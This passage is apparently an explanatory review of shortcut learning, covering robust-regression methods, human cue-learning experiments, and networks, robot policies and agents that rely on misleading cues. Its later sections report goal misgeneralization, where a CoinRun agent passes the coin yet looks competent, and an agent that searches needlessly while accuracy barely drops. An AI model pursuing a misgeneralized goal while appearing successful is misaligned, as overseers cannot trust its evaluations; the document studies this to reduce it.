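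What counts as a cause also depends on how designers define the criterion. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label images, the image is a cause of the label. If the criterion is instead a tumour biopsy result, an X-ray of the same patient does not cause it. So a shadow on an X-ray could be a causal cue to a radiologist's report but a non-causal cue to the biopsy result.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, show that causal weights may be needlessly cautious when changes are mild. Their example has one observed cause and one hidden variable:

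cause = shift + hidden variable + noise

criterion = cause + 2 × hidden variable + noise

The hidden variable and the noise terms all have a variance of 1, and in training the shift is +1 or −1 at random. The causal weight is 1, since raising the cause by one unit raises the criterion by one unit. But a high value of the cause also suggests a high value of the hidden variable, so ordinary regression gives a weight of 1.67. The additional 0.67 treats the cause as a non-causal cue to something else. These equations give the following mean squared errors for shifts of different sizes:

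| Shift in the cause | Causal weight (1.00) | Ordinary regression (1.67) | Anchor regression (1.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 |

The causal weight gives the same error whatever the shift, but ordinary regression gives a lower error until the shift is twice as large as those in training.

Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It requires a variable, the anchor, that records where the data came from, such as the hospital or the year. The method splits a policy's errors into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by a constant, γ. When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, provided that they go in the same directions. The table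 uses a γ of 5, which protects against shifts up to about 2.24 times as large. Designers therefore have to say how large a shift they expect, which is more realistic than assuming either no shift or an unlimited one.

Raising γ without limit leads to the causal weight in this example, but not always. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) compares anchor regression with causal regularization and constructs a case with two environments in which anchor regression never reaches the causal weights. When the anchor only records the environment, the penalty acts only on differences in average error between environments. With two environments, equal averages are a single condition, which many combinations of weights can meet if there are several cues.

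Causal weights can also predict poorly after large changes that affect something other than the observed causes. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the hidden variable shifts, and the causal weight has a larger error than ordinary regression at every size of shift. In simulations from *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020), the causal solution stayed accurate when the observed predictor shifted but not when a hidden variable or the criterion did. The paper's proposed method stayed accurate in all three cases, as long as the training environments already differed in the direction of the shift.

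### What the observed environments cannot show

A cue that behaves differently in two environments is not stable across them, but one that behaves the same in every observed environment may still fail in the next. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that one can test stability in the training environments but must assume it for a new environment without labels. They believe that nothing useful can be proved about new environments without such an assumption.

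Agreement across training environments can be more misleading when there are few of them. Suppose two hospitals supply the training data, and a policy can use two cues, A and B. Among patients with a disease, A averages 1 at the first hospital and 2 at the second, while B averages 2 at the first and 1 at the second. The averages among healthy patients are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each cue is unstable, but their sum averages 3 among sick patients at both hospitals, so it looks stable. At a new hospital where both cues average −1 among sick patients, the sum would average −2, and a policy that relied on it would tend to classify those patients as healthy. A third training hospital where both cues averaged 1 among sick patients would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there.

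Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in their linear model, invariant risk minimization is sure to find the policy that uses only stable features if there are more training environments than unstable feature dimensions. With fewer environments, the policy that best meets the method's objective relies on unstable features and has a lower training error than the stable policy. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more examples from the same environments, such as more X-rays from the same two hospitals, would not help.

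Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee has a more demanding condition. For an input with d dimensions and a representation that keeps r of them, it requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, which is about 100 when d is 100 and r is 10. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no guarantee for nonlinear policies.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show why good results in training don't guarantee that a policy will ignore unstable features elsewhere. They construct a nonlinear policy that uses only stable features for inputs like those in the training environments, and all features for other inputs. In training, it is almost identical to the ideal policy and incurs almost no penalty. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary policy, and nearly all its answers are wrong if the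 unstable features have reversed their relation to the criterion.

This proves that such a policy exists and would incur almost no penalty, but not that training a real network would produce it. Experiments are needed to compare methods of this kind with ordinary training on real data. The proof shows that a low penalty is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the full range of possible ones, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

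### Re-weighting unstable cues

Eastwood and colleagues object to discarding unstable cues. In the coloured digits, colour is a better guide than shape even in the test environment, as long as the policy accounts for the reversal in colour's meaning. A few labelled test pictures would reveal the reversal. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, is designed to learn it without such labels by using predictions from the stable cue.

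This requires the stable cue to carry some information about the criterion in the new environment. It also assumes that, among cases with the same criterion value, the stable and unstable cues are independent in each environment. The cues may be correlated overall, but only because both are related to the criterion. The earlier check on grey hair and lined skin, which compared people of the same age, tests for this independence.

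Suppose a policy trained on the digits meets a new environment where red pictures, which used to be mostly high digits, are high only 10% of the time. High and low labels are equally common. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Use shape to give each new picture a probability of being high, either 0.75 or 0.25. These probabilities serve as provisional labels.
2. Estimate how accurate the provisional labels are. If we draw a label at random using these probabilities, it is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whether the true label is high or low.
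3. Fit a classifier that predicts the provisional labels from colour. Among red pictures, 40% of them are high.
4. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels. The corrected chance that a red picture is high is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true figure.
5. Combine the two cues by adding the log odds from shape and from colour, and subtracting the log odds of the base rate, which are zero here.

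A red picture with a high shape now has odds of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 of being high, which is a 25% chance. The policy calls it low and is right 90% of the time overall, although it learned only from a cue that is right 75% of the time. With a weaker stable cue, the policy would need more unlabelled pictures to learn the same thing about colour. In the experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, this adjustment raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled pictures from the test environment.

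The proof depends on the independence assumption. Eastwood and colleagues give an example with two cues that are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one world, the criterion is 1 only when both cues are 1, and in the other, only when the stable cue is 1 and the unstable cue is 0. The unstable cue has opposite meanings in the two worlds, but no algorithm could tell them apart without labels, because the unlabelled data and the stable cue's relation to the criterion are the same in both.

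The assumption could also fail for the digits. Suppose someone coloured the new pictures to match their shapes 90% of the time, ignoring the labels. Red pictures would be high 70% of the time, but the correction in step 4 would give 1.3, which the algorithm cuts to 1. It would then rely entirely on colour and be right 70% of the time, when shape alone would have achieved 75%. An analyst who saw the impossible value of 1.3 would know that something was wrong. With 60% agreement, the corrected figure would be a plausible 0.70 when the truth was 0.55, so the analyst would have no such warning.

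The adjustment can help even when the assumption is violated. In one such simulation, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, though Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment. The gains were smaller on real images. Accuracy on sketches rose from 69.7% to 71.8% in a test where the environments were picture styles, and all the methods performed similarly on a set of medical images.

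Eastwood and colleagues' method needs a stable predictor with accurate probabilities, which they consider perhaps its greatest practical challenge. In the main experiments they used the penalty from invariant risk minimization to find one, so the limits on what a few environments can show apply here too. If the supposedly stable cue has itself changed, the provisional labels will be wrong in ways that step 2 cannot detect, because it estimates their accuracy from the predictor's own probabilities.

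## Experiments on people whose cues change in validity

Most of the methods above must work in a new environment without any true outcomes from it. People often have an easier task because they find out afterwards whether they were right. Psychologists have studied how people learn from such feedback since the 1950s, and in some experiments they changed the cues' validity partway through. The results give an idea of how quickly a learner with feedback can stop relying on a cue that no longer works.

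### Learning which cues to use

In a multiple-cue probability learning task, a person repeatedly predicts a number or a category from several imperfect cues and sees the right answer after each prediction. In a version from *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?* (2025), participants predict whether an art critic will give a picture a high or a low rating. The pictures differ in background colour, orientation, dot colour and number of dots. Each feature has two values, which makes 16 pictures, and each picture has its own probability of a high rating. A computer draws the rating at random using that probability, so even someone who knew all 16 probabilities would make mistakes.

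Early studies found that people come to use cues according to their validity. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) summarizes a 1962 experiment in which Summers showed ninth-grade students three visual cues that differed in validity. The students responded to several cues at once and used each in proportion to its validity throughout the session.

Peterson, Hammond and Summers reported more detailed figures in 1965. They asked 57 people to make 200 predictions from three cues whose best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. People's own weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, so they ranked the cues correctly but weighted them a little too evenly. Their achievement was about 0.73, against a possible 0.83. The correlation between their predictions and the best predictions, which equals G × R_s, was about 0.85. Since R_s was about 0.90, G must have been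 about 0.94. Inconsistency (R_s) therefore lowered their achievement slightly more than poor weighting (G) did.

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) cites several experiments in which people new to a task relied at first on the cues that stood out most rather than on the most valid ones.

People also seem to have trouble with a cue that points in an unexpected direction. In *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (2016), 107 students watched two computer players compete for three boxes by putting tokens in them. In each of 400 rounds, a student opened one box and guessed the overall winner. Only one box helped predict the winner, and it was right 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. When it was right at least 95% of the time, students quickly learned to open it. At 75% or 85%, they opened it only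 somewhat more often than chance, even at the end.

For half the groups, the player with *fewer* tokens in the informative box usually won. The box was just as informative as before, but students used it less. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Holzworth describes a similar result from 1965, in which twelve-year-olds learned a positive relation between two lengths better than a negative one. A regression learns a negative weight as easily as a positive one. That is an advantage when an odd cue is real, but the regression will learn the cue just as easily when it is a quirk of the training data.

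### When the validities change

In another experiment from 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers asked 29 nurses to make 200 predictions from three cues and showed them the true value after each one. For the first 100 trials, the weights of the cues were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The experimenters then switched them to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The nurses had weighted the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the switch they did not do so until the third block of 20.

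If the cues were uncorrelated and equally variable, the old rule's predictions would correlate only 0.20 with the new rule's, so a nurse who kept her old weights after the switch would have reached a fifth of the achievement possible under the new rule.

The nurses' recovery was faster than simple averaging would have produced, though it looks slow. Someone who gave all past trials equal weight would have favoured the first cue over the third until the last trial, when the two would have tied. The nurses must have either given recent trials more weight or noticed the change and started again. We can't tell which from the averages, because the group's weights would have changed gradually even if each nurse had switched suddenly, but at a different moment.

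Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010), in *Learning in a changing environment*, ran three experiments with both abrupt and gradual changes in cue validity. People responded to both, with no evidence that they adapted to them in qualitatively different ways. They also had good insight into what they had learned, contrary to earlier claims that people learn such tasks without awareness.

Speekenbrink and Shanks then fitted formal learning models to find out what people learn. People might learn a global rule, such as a weight for each cue, that applies to every case. Or they might learn locally, remembering particular cases and making each prediction from the most similar ones. After cue validities change, a few surprising outcomes can correct a global weight for all future cases, but a person who relies on remembered cases needs new experience with each kind of case. A local model (the Associative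 Learning Model) and a global one (the Bayesian Linear Filter) both fitted the first two experiments. The third experiment, designed to separate the two accounts, gave more support to global learning.

More recent experiments do find that people treat sudden and gradual changes differently. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, participants moved a paddle around a ring to catch the next beam from a star. The average direction of the beams jumped occasionally in one experiment and drifted in the other, with 30 people in each. The learning rate was how far people moved the paddle as a fraction of their last error. Large errors led to much higher learning rates when the direction jumped, but the size of the error mattered much less when it drifted. This is roughly what an ideal statistician would do, since a large error is good evidence of a jump but not of faster drift. A reviewer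 objected to calling the behaviour ideal, because people often left the paddle still after small errors and the model was built to do the same.

The beam task has no cues apart from earlier beams, which may explain why its results differ from those of Speekenbrink and Shanks. A large error in the beam task suggests that the star has moved. With three cues, a large error could mean that the validity of any one of them has changed, or that the outcome was unusually noisy.

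People can also learn how changeable an environment is. Participants in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) used higher learning rates in a volatile environment than in a stable one, even when the two alternated at random from trial to trial. But Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that people in a perceptual task with sudden changes relied on their earlier beliefs less than an ideal observer would.

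In many of these studies, participants knew that a change might come. The beam experimenters explained the jumps or drifts to participants beforehand and used a short quiz to check that they understood. In *Doubting what you already know* (2020), 58 people predicted a target's location from three arrows, knowing that the useful arrow would occasionally become irrelevant and another would take over. *Probability estimation*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, describes a study of how people track a changing probability. The researchers could replicate the accuracy of earlier studies only when they told participants about the changes and made it more effortful to update a prediction. Experiments that give such notice may therefore overstate how well people cope with unannounced changes.

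### Five decades of results

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper examines how well people use cues across 259 task environments from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, predictability (R_e) 0.79, matching (G) 0.81 and consistency (R_s) 0.80. If the judges had applied their own weights with perfect consistency, their average achievement would have been 0.64.

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 published version used a slightly different set of studies from the working paper, with 249 environments from 86 papers. It reached the same main conclusions, but some averages changed. For tasks without learning trials, achievement is 0.44 in the working paper and 0.41 in the published version, while matching is 0.70 in the working paper and 0.63 in the published version. The figures below come from the working paper and are best read as approximate.

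Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more. It had almost no correlation with predictability (−0.01), so people chose weights about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. Experts did not match the environment better than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for task differences, though they applied their weights more consistently. Practice improved achievement, which averaged 0.60 in tasks with learning trials and 0.44 in tasks without them, and the advantage remained after similar controls.

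### Outcomes and information about the task

After a prediction, an experimenter can tell a person the true outcome (outcome feedback), how the person has been weighting the cues (cognitive feedback) or how the cues really relate to the criterion (task information). Karelaia and Hogarth compared achievement in the first and last blocks of trials under each kind:

| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain |
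|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The gains in the table are larger with no feedback than with outcome feedback, but they are hard to compare directly because groups that start lower have more room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore used regressions to control for starting levels and other features of the tasks. In these regressions, task information was associated with larger gains in G × R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the judge, while outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable benefit. Task information had no significant effect on the gain in achievement itself, so the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests.

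Individual experiments also suggest that people judge better when they are shown how valid each cue is. Holzworth describes a 1965 experiment in which Todd and Hammond had 72 undergraduates estimate a number from the size of a circle and the positions of a chord and a pointer. Students who could compare their own reliance on each cue with its validity did better than those who saw only the right answers. Seeing the right answers as well as this comparison gave no further benefit. In the same year, Newton asked people to predict school grades from four cues and found that accuracy improved significantly in the three feedback conditions that included the cues' validities.

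The likely reason is that a single outcome provides little information about any one cue. If a prediction is wrong, the weights may be bad or the outcome may be noisy. Suppose a statistician knows that a cue's validity used to be 0.6 and runs a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate. She needs about 57 new outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.3, and about 20 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to zero. Participants in an experiment have to do something similar from memory, for several cues at once. Task information spares them this work because somebody else has already estimated the validities from many cases.

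The nurses did eventually reorder their weights from outcomes alone, and task information helps only while it is up to date. If someone had given the nurses the correct validities on the first trial and never revised them, the information would have been badly misleading after the hundredth.

### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik would have objected to many of these experiments because they test many people in one artificial situation. In his approach, called representative design, experimenters sample situations as well as people. They must draw the situations from the ones people normally meet and keep the cues' natural validities and overlaps.

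Karelaia and Hogarth admit that their 259 environments hardly meet this standard. Most of the laboratory tasks had no redundancy between cues, while every field study they could classify had some. This difference may affect the results, since achievement in tasks with high redundancy averaged 0.61 in the field and 0.36 in the laboratory, although only seven of these tasks were from the laboratory.

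Sampling too narrowly can also make people overconfident. In the Brunswik Society's 2020 newsletter, Stephen Broomell proposes that when the cues around us agree, we trust them as guides to things far beyond our surroundings. His example is tornadoes in the southeastern United States, which has no single tornado season. Compared with experts, who use records for the whole region, residents on average overestimated the likelihood of tornadoes in summer and underestimated it in winter and at night.

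For someone testing a model, representative design means counting environments as well as cases. Suppose testers draw n environments at random from those where people will use the policy, and a cue is valid in all of them. The 95% upper limit on the share of environments where the cue fails is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 45% for five environments, 14% for 20 and 5% for about 60.

These limits can supply the probability missing from the earlier decision about whether to keep an unexpected cue. For designers who care only about expected achievement, four environments without a failure would be enough to meet the 61% limit. Designers who weigh losses ten times as heavily as gains would need about 20 environments without a failure to meet the 14% limit for a collapse, and about 70 to meet the 4% limit for a reversal.

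Drawing the environments at random is difficult. Testers usually have data from whichever hospitals agreed to share it, which may be unusually alike, and they cannot sample next year's patients.

### Learners and fixed policies

The nurses recovered because they kept learning, but many deployed models have fixed weights. A model with the nurses' first set of weights would have had a G of 0.20 just after the switch and the same G a hundred trials later. Retraining would help, but how much depends on the data used. A regression on all 200 trials would give the three cues equal weights, for a G of about 0.77 in the new environment. A regression on only the last 100 would recover the new weights, apart from sampling error. But discarding old data is wasteful if the environment hasn't changed, so whoever retrains the model has to judge whether it has changed.

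People do not always get the feedback that the nurses had. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) left studies with feedback out of *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* because they wanted to represent everyday judgment. They point out that business managers hear little about how accurate their judgments are, and that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right because the patient does not return. A physician who gets no feedback may keep using a cue that has failed, much as a fixed model would.

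A model that always gives the same output for the same input has an advantage over people, because it avoids the inconsistency that lowered the achievement of Karelaia and Hogarth's judges.

A hospital monitoring a deployed model would also need outcomes from about 57 patients to have a good chance of noticing that a cue's validity had halved from 0.6. If the model predicts five-year survival, the hospital will have to wait five years after the change to confirm that any of those patients survived.

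## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in training

The experimenters who tested the nurses set the validity of each cue themselves, so they knew it exactly. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a neural network. They add a cue that predicts the label in the training data, break that link in the test data and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The experiment with coloured digits described earlier used this design.

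### Planting a single pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, planted a one-pixel cue in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and horses. They enlarged each picture to 50,176 pixels and replaced one pixel, whose new position and colour depended on the category and varied a little from picture to picture. They trained two standard image classifiers on these pictures, then tested them on new pictures with the right pixel for the category, with another category's pixel, and with no planted pixel.

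Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right pixel and at or below the chance level of 10% with the wrong one. With no pixel, accuracy was close to chance, though one of the two networks did somewhat better.

Swapping a cue is more informative than removing it, because a network that follows a misleading pixel will be right less often than the 10% expected from guessing. Removing the cue also makes a picture unlike anything in training. In a related experiment, the planted cue was faint noise over the whole picture, with a different average brightness for each category. The networks did worse with no noise than with the wrong category's noise, so part of the loss after removal probably came from the pictures looking unfamiliar.

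Training first on ordinary photographs did not prevent a network from relying on the planted pixel. One network reached nearly 90% accuracy on the ordinary photographs. After further training on pictures with the pixel, it scored 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when they were missing. In another test, only three of the ten categories had a pixel. The network recognised the other seven from the photographs themselves, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but depended entirely on the pixel for the three that had one.

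The experimenters changed only the pixel, so they could be sure that it caused the change in the answers. Observing an unaltered model on natural pictures could not have shown this so directly. But because they planted the cue themselves, the experiment gives no estimate of how often real datasets contain one. Malhotra and colleagues think that similar biases may well exist in popular datasets, which is plausible.

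### Predictivity and availability

Both the pixel and the object's shape reliably indicated the category, so reliability alone does not explain why the networks used the pixel. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, which they measure as the proportion of cases it would classify correctly on its own. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

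Predictivity is cue validity expressed as a proportion instead of a correlation. The network's reliance on a feature is cue utilization. Availability is one reason utilization can differ from validity, even with plentiful training data.

Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties independently by generating data from two hidden numbers, each tending to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The "core" number had a predictivity of 0.90, and the "shortcut" number usually had less. They multiplied each number by a scaling factor and spread the result across 100 inputs. A larger factor makes the number account for more of the variation in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

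They then gave each trained network a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and measured how closely its answers followed each number. They subtracted the same measure for the best possible classifier, because some reliance on the weaker feature is usually right. The result, called shortcut bias, corresponds to poor matching in the lens model.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

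A mathematical analysis of wide networks with one such layer gives a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

scale × μ

where μ is the feature's average in the positive class, measured in standard deviations of its noise. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. The weaker feature should therefore dominate once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The proof uses several approximations, so the rule is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

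Training may do little to correct such a bias because the wrong weights reduce training accuracy only slightly. In one of Hermann and colleagues' settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, and the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. The best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. A classifier with these weights swapped is right 88.7% of the time, and this small difference is another example of Dawes's flat maximum. But if the shortcut's relation to the label reverses, the best classifier is still right 75% of the time and the other only 34%.

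Experiments with pictures gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably. Networks they trained to classify birds on backgrounds of land or water also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour improved accuracy on pictures where the background did not match the bird.

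A shortcut's availability and validity are harder to separate in a trained network than in a designed dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from the network itself and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. A high measured availability could therefore partly reflect high validity.

### Features that people ignore

People and neural networks can learn from the same pictures but use different features. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), people and networks named the object in pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, a network trained on photographs. VGG-16 is now old, but *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural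 Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 reassessment of 52 networks of many types. Some of the newer ones relied more on shape, but all still depended substantially more on texture than people did.

People may rely on shape simply because they have had years to learn that it is reliable, so Malhotra and others ran an experiment in 2022 with made-up objects. Shape predicted an object's category, and so did one other feature, such as the colour of a segment or the location of a patch. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) reports that people relied strongly on shape and could not learn to use some of the other features at all, whereas networks relied strongly on those same features.

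The experimenters also first trained some networks on data in which shape, but not texture, predicted the category. These networks still used the other features afterwards, even when the experimenters froze 49 of a network's 50 layers to preserve the earlier learning. Bowers and colleagues conclude that different training histories probably do not explain the gap. The evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because a short course of training on shape is far from equivalent to a human childhood.

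Another explanation is the cue's availability. The 2020 experiment had no human participants, but people would probably ignore its planted pixel however valid it was, because the pixel is nearly invisible to the naked eye. Malhotra and colleagues replaced their network's first layer with fixed edge-detecting filters modelled on cells in the early visual cortex. The network then depended much less on the pixel but lost some overall accuracy.

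Networks may also neglect shape for different reasons. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks from scratch on simple artificial pictures. Some designs could not learn to use shape at all, while others could but relied on colour or texture when those also predicted the category. Training on more examples where shape is useful might help the second kind of network but not the first.

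### Policies that act

A policy that chooses actions can fail while still looking competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

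Counting coins would have hidden much of this by making the agent look partly successful. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often on the way. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Every level also ended at a wall, which the agent could have used as a cue instead of the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, which suggests that it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions, and that neither had learned to use the coin.

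In a maze version, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line, so the agent could have learned to follow either the colour or the shape. In the test, it could go to a red line, which matched the shape, or a yellow gem, which matched the colour. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there.

Another experiment concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This works well on the recordings, where the light is on because the expert has already started braking. On the road, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so a policy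 that waits for the light never starts braking.

Suppose an expert driver repeats the previous action 95% of the time. A policy that copies the previous action will be right 95% of the time, even on held-out recordings, but it will never begin to brake. Testing on those recordings cannot reveal the fault, because the previous actions in them were chosen by the expert and not by the policy.

De Haan and colleagues planted a misleading cue in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In the table-tennis game Pong, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

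De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving simulation by Wang and others, which compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history had a lower prediction error (0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The results varied a lot between drives. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues' own tests used simplified environments with the misleading cue explicitly added, but describes copying past actions as a widespread problem among policies that see their history.

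### Robots and language-model agents

These experiments are several years old and used small networks. Recent robot policies are much larger, and many are vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They start from models that already handle images and language, so one might expect them to follow the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted a misleading cue using a real robot arm and two cameras. In the training data, each camera's view always came with its own instruction. The experimenters further trained a policy called π0 on these data, then swapped the pairings. The policy often carried out the task that matched the camera instead of the instruction, and its success rate was only 0.2.

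Xing and colleagues also found similar behaviour without planting a cue. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many sources. In a simulated scene, they instructed each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three instead consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part. This is evidence that policies learn such shortcuts from real training data, but Xing and colleagues could not identify exactly which features triggered the wrong task.

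Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that could read the instructions. A likely reason, given in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), is that in many datasets the scene alone is a strong clue to the expected task.

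A policy can also respond to an instruction in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy for which the word "red" triggered a downward movement, because red objects had been low in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes instructions that trigger familiar movements even when the named object is somewhere else. A test that only checks whether the policy responds to the instruction would miss both errors.

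The training data do not fully determine which cue a policy uses. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained seven robot models on the same two simulated tasks, each paired with its own camera view, then swapped the views. Two small models never took the shortcut of following the camera view, while some larger ones often did. The policy built on the underlying model with the best general benchmark scores had a high shortcut rate. A policy that avoids the shortcut can still fail to do either task. Of the two small models, only the one previously trained on robot actions had some success at every camera distance.

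Language-model agents can learn misleading cues about when to use a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a web search tool and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agent earned a reward for each correct final answer. In one training run, every factual question began with a line that looked like a label from a web index.

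The experimenters then put the same line in front of grade-school maths problems, where a search is useless. The search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Reliance on a cue is usually inferred from a loss of accuracy, which would have missed nearly all of this effect. Detecting it requires measuring the decision that the cue influences, in this case whether to search.

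Putting a line that looked like computer code before the maths problems in training did not produce a comparable rise in Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got much better at the maths. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

To separate the effect of learning from that of the cue's meaning, the researchers put the code-like lines on the factual questions. The lines raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, so a cue's meaning seems to matter too. A label that already suggests searching may be more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, as a signal to search. The claim that better performance makes shortcuts more likely is less secure because it depends on comparing one task the agent learned with one it didn't.

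### What reduces the reliance

A few training cases that contradict the cue can greatly reduce a policy's reliance on it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, kept the coins in the last 20% of the level during training, but the agent learned to reach coins anywhere. Sometimes training needs more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

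Leaving the cue out of some training cases may be less effective than including cases where following it gives the wrong answer. When 90% of Malhotra and colleagues' training pictures had the planted pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The pixel was missing from a tenth of the training pictures but matched the correct category whenever it appeared, whereas placing the coin randomly makes "move right" the wrong rule. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the difference between missing and misleading cues is worth testing.

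For the robot arm, Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, taken from both cameras. The success rate on the crossed pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the policy stopped relying on the camera viewpoint. Generating artificial views of each scene from the other camera's position raised the success rate to 0.55.

Their theory helps explain why overlap matters. For two sets of recordings that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task, a measure of how strongly they are related, is

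4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each set, C is zero and the measure is 1. With five equally common viewpoints and five tasks in each, it falls to 0.30. But the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which set a recording came from. Variety dilutes the link, whereas recordings shared between the sets, like those of the third object, begin to break it.

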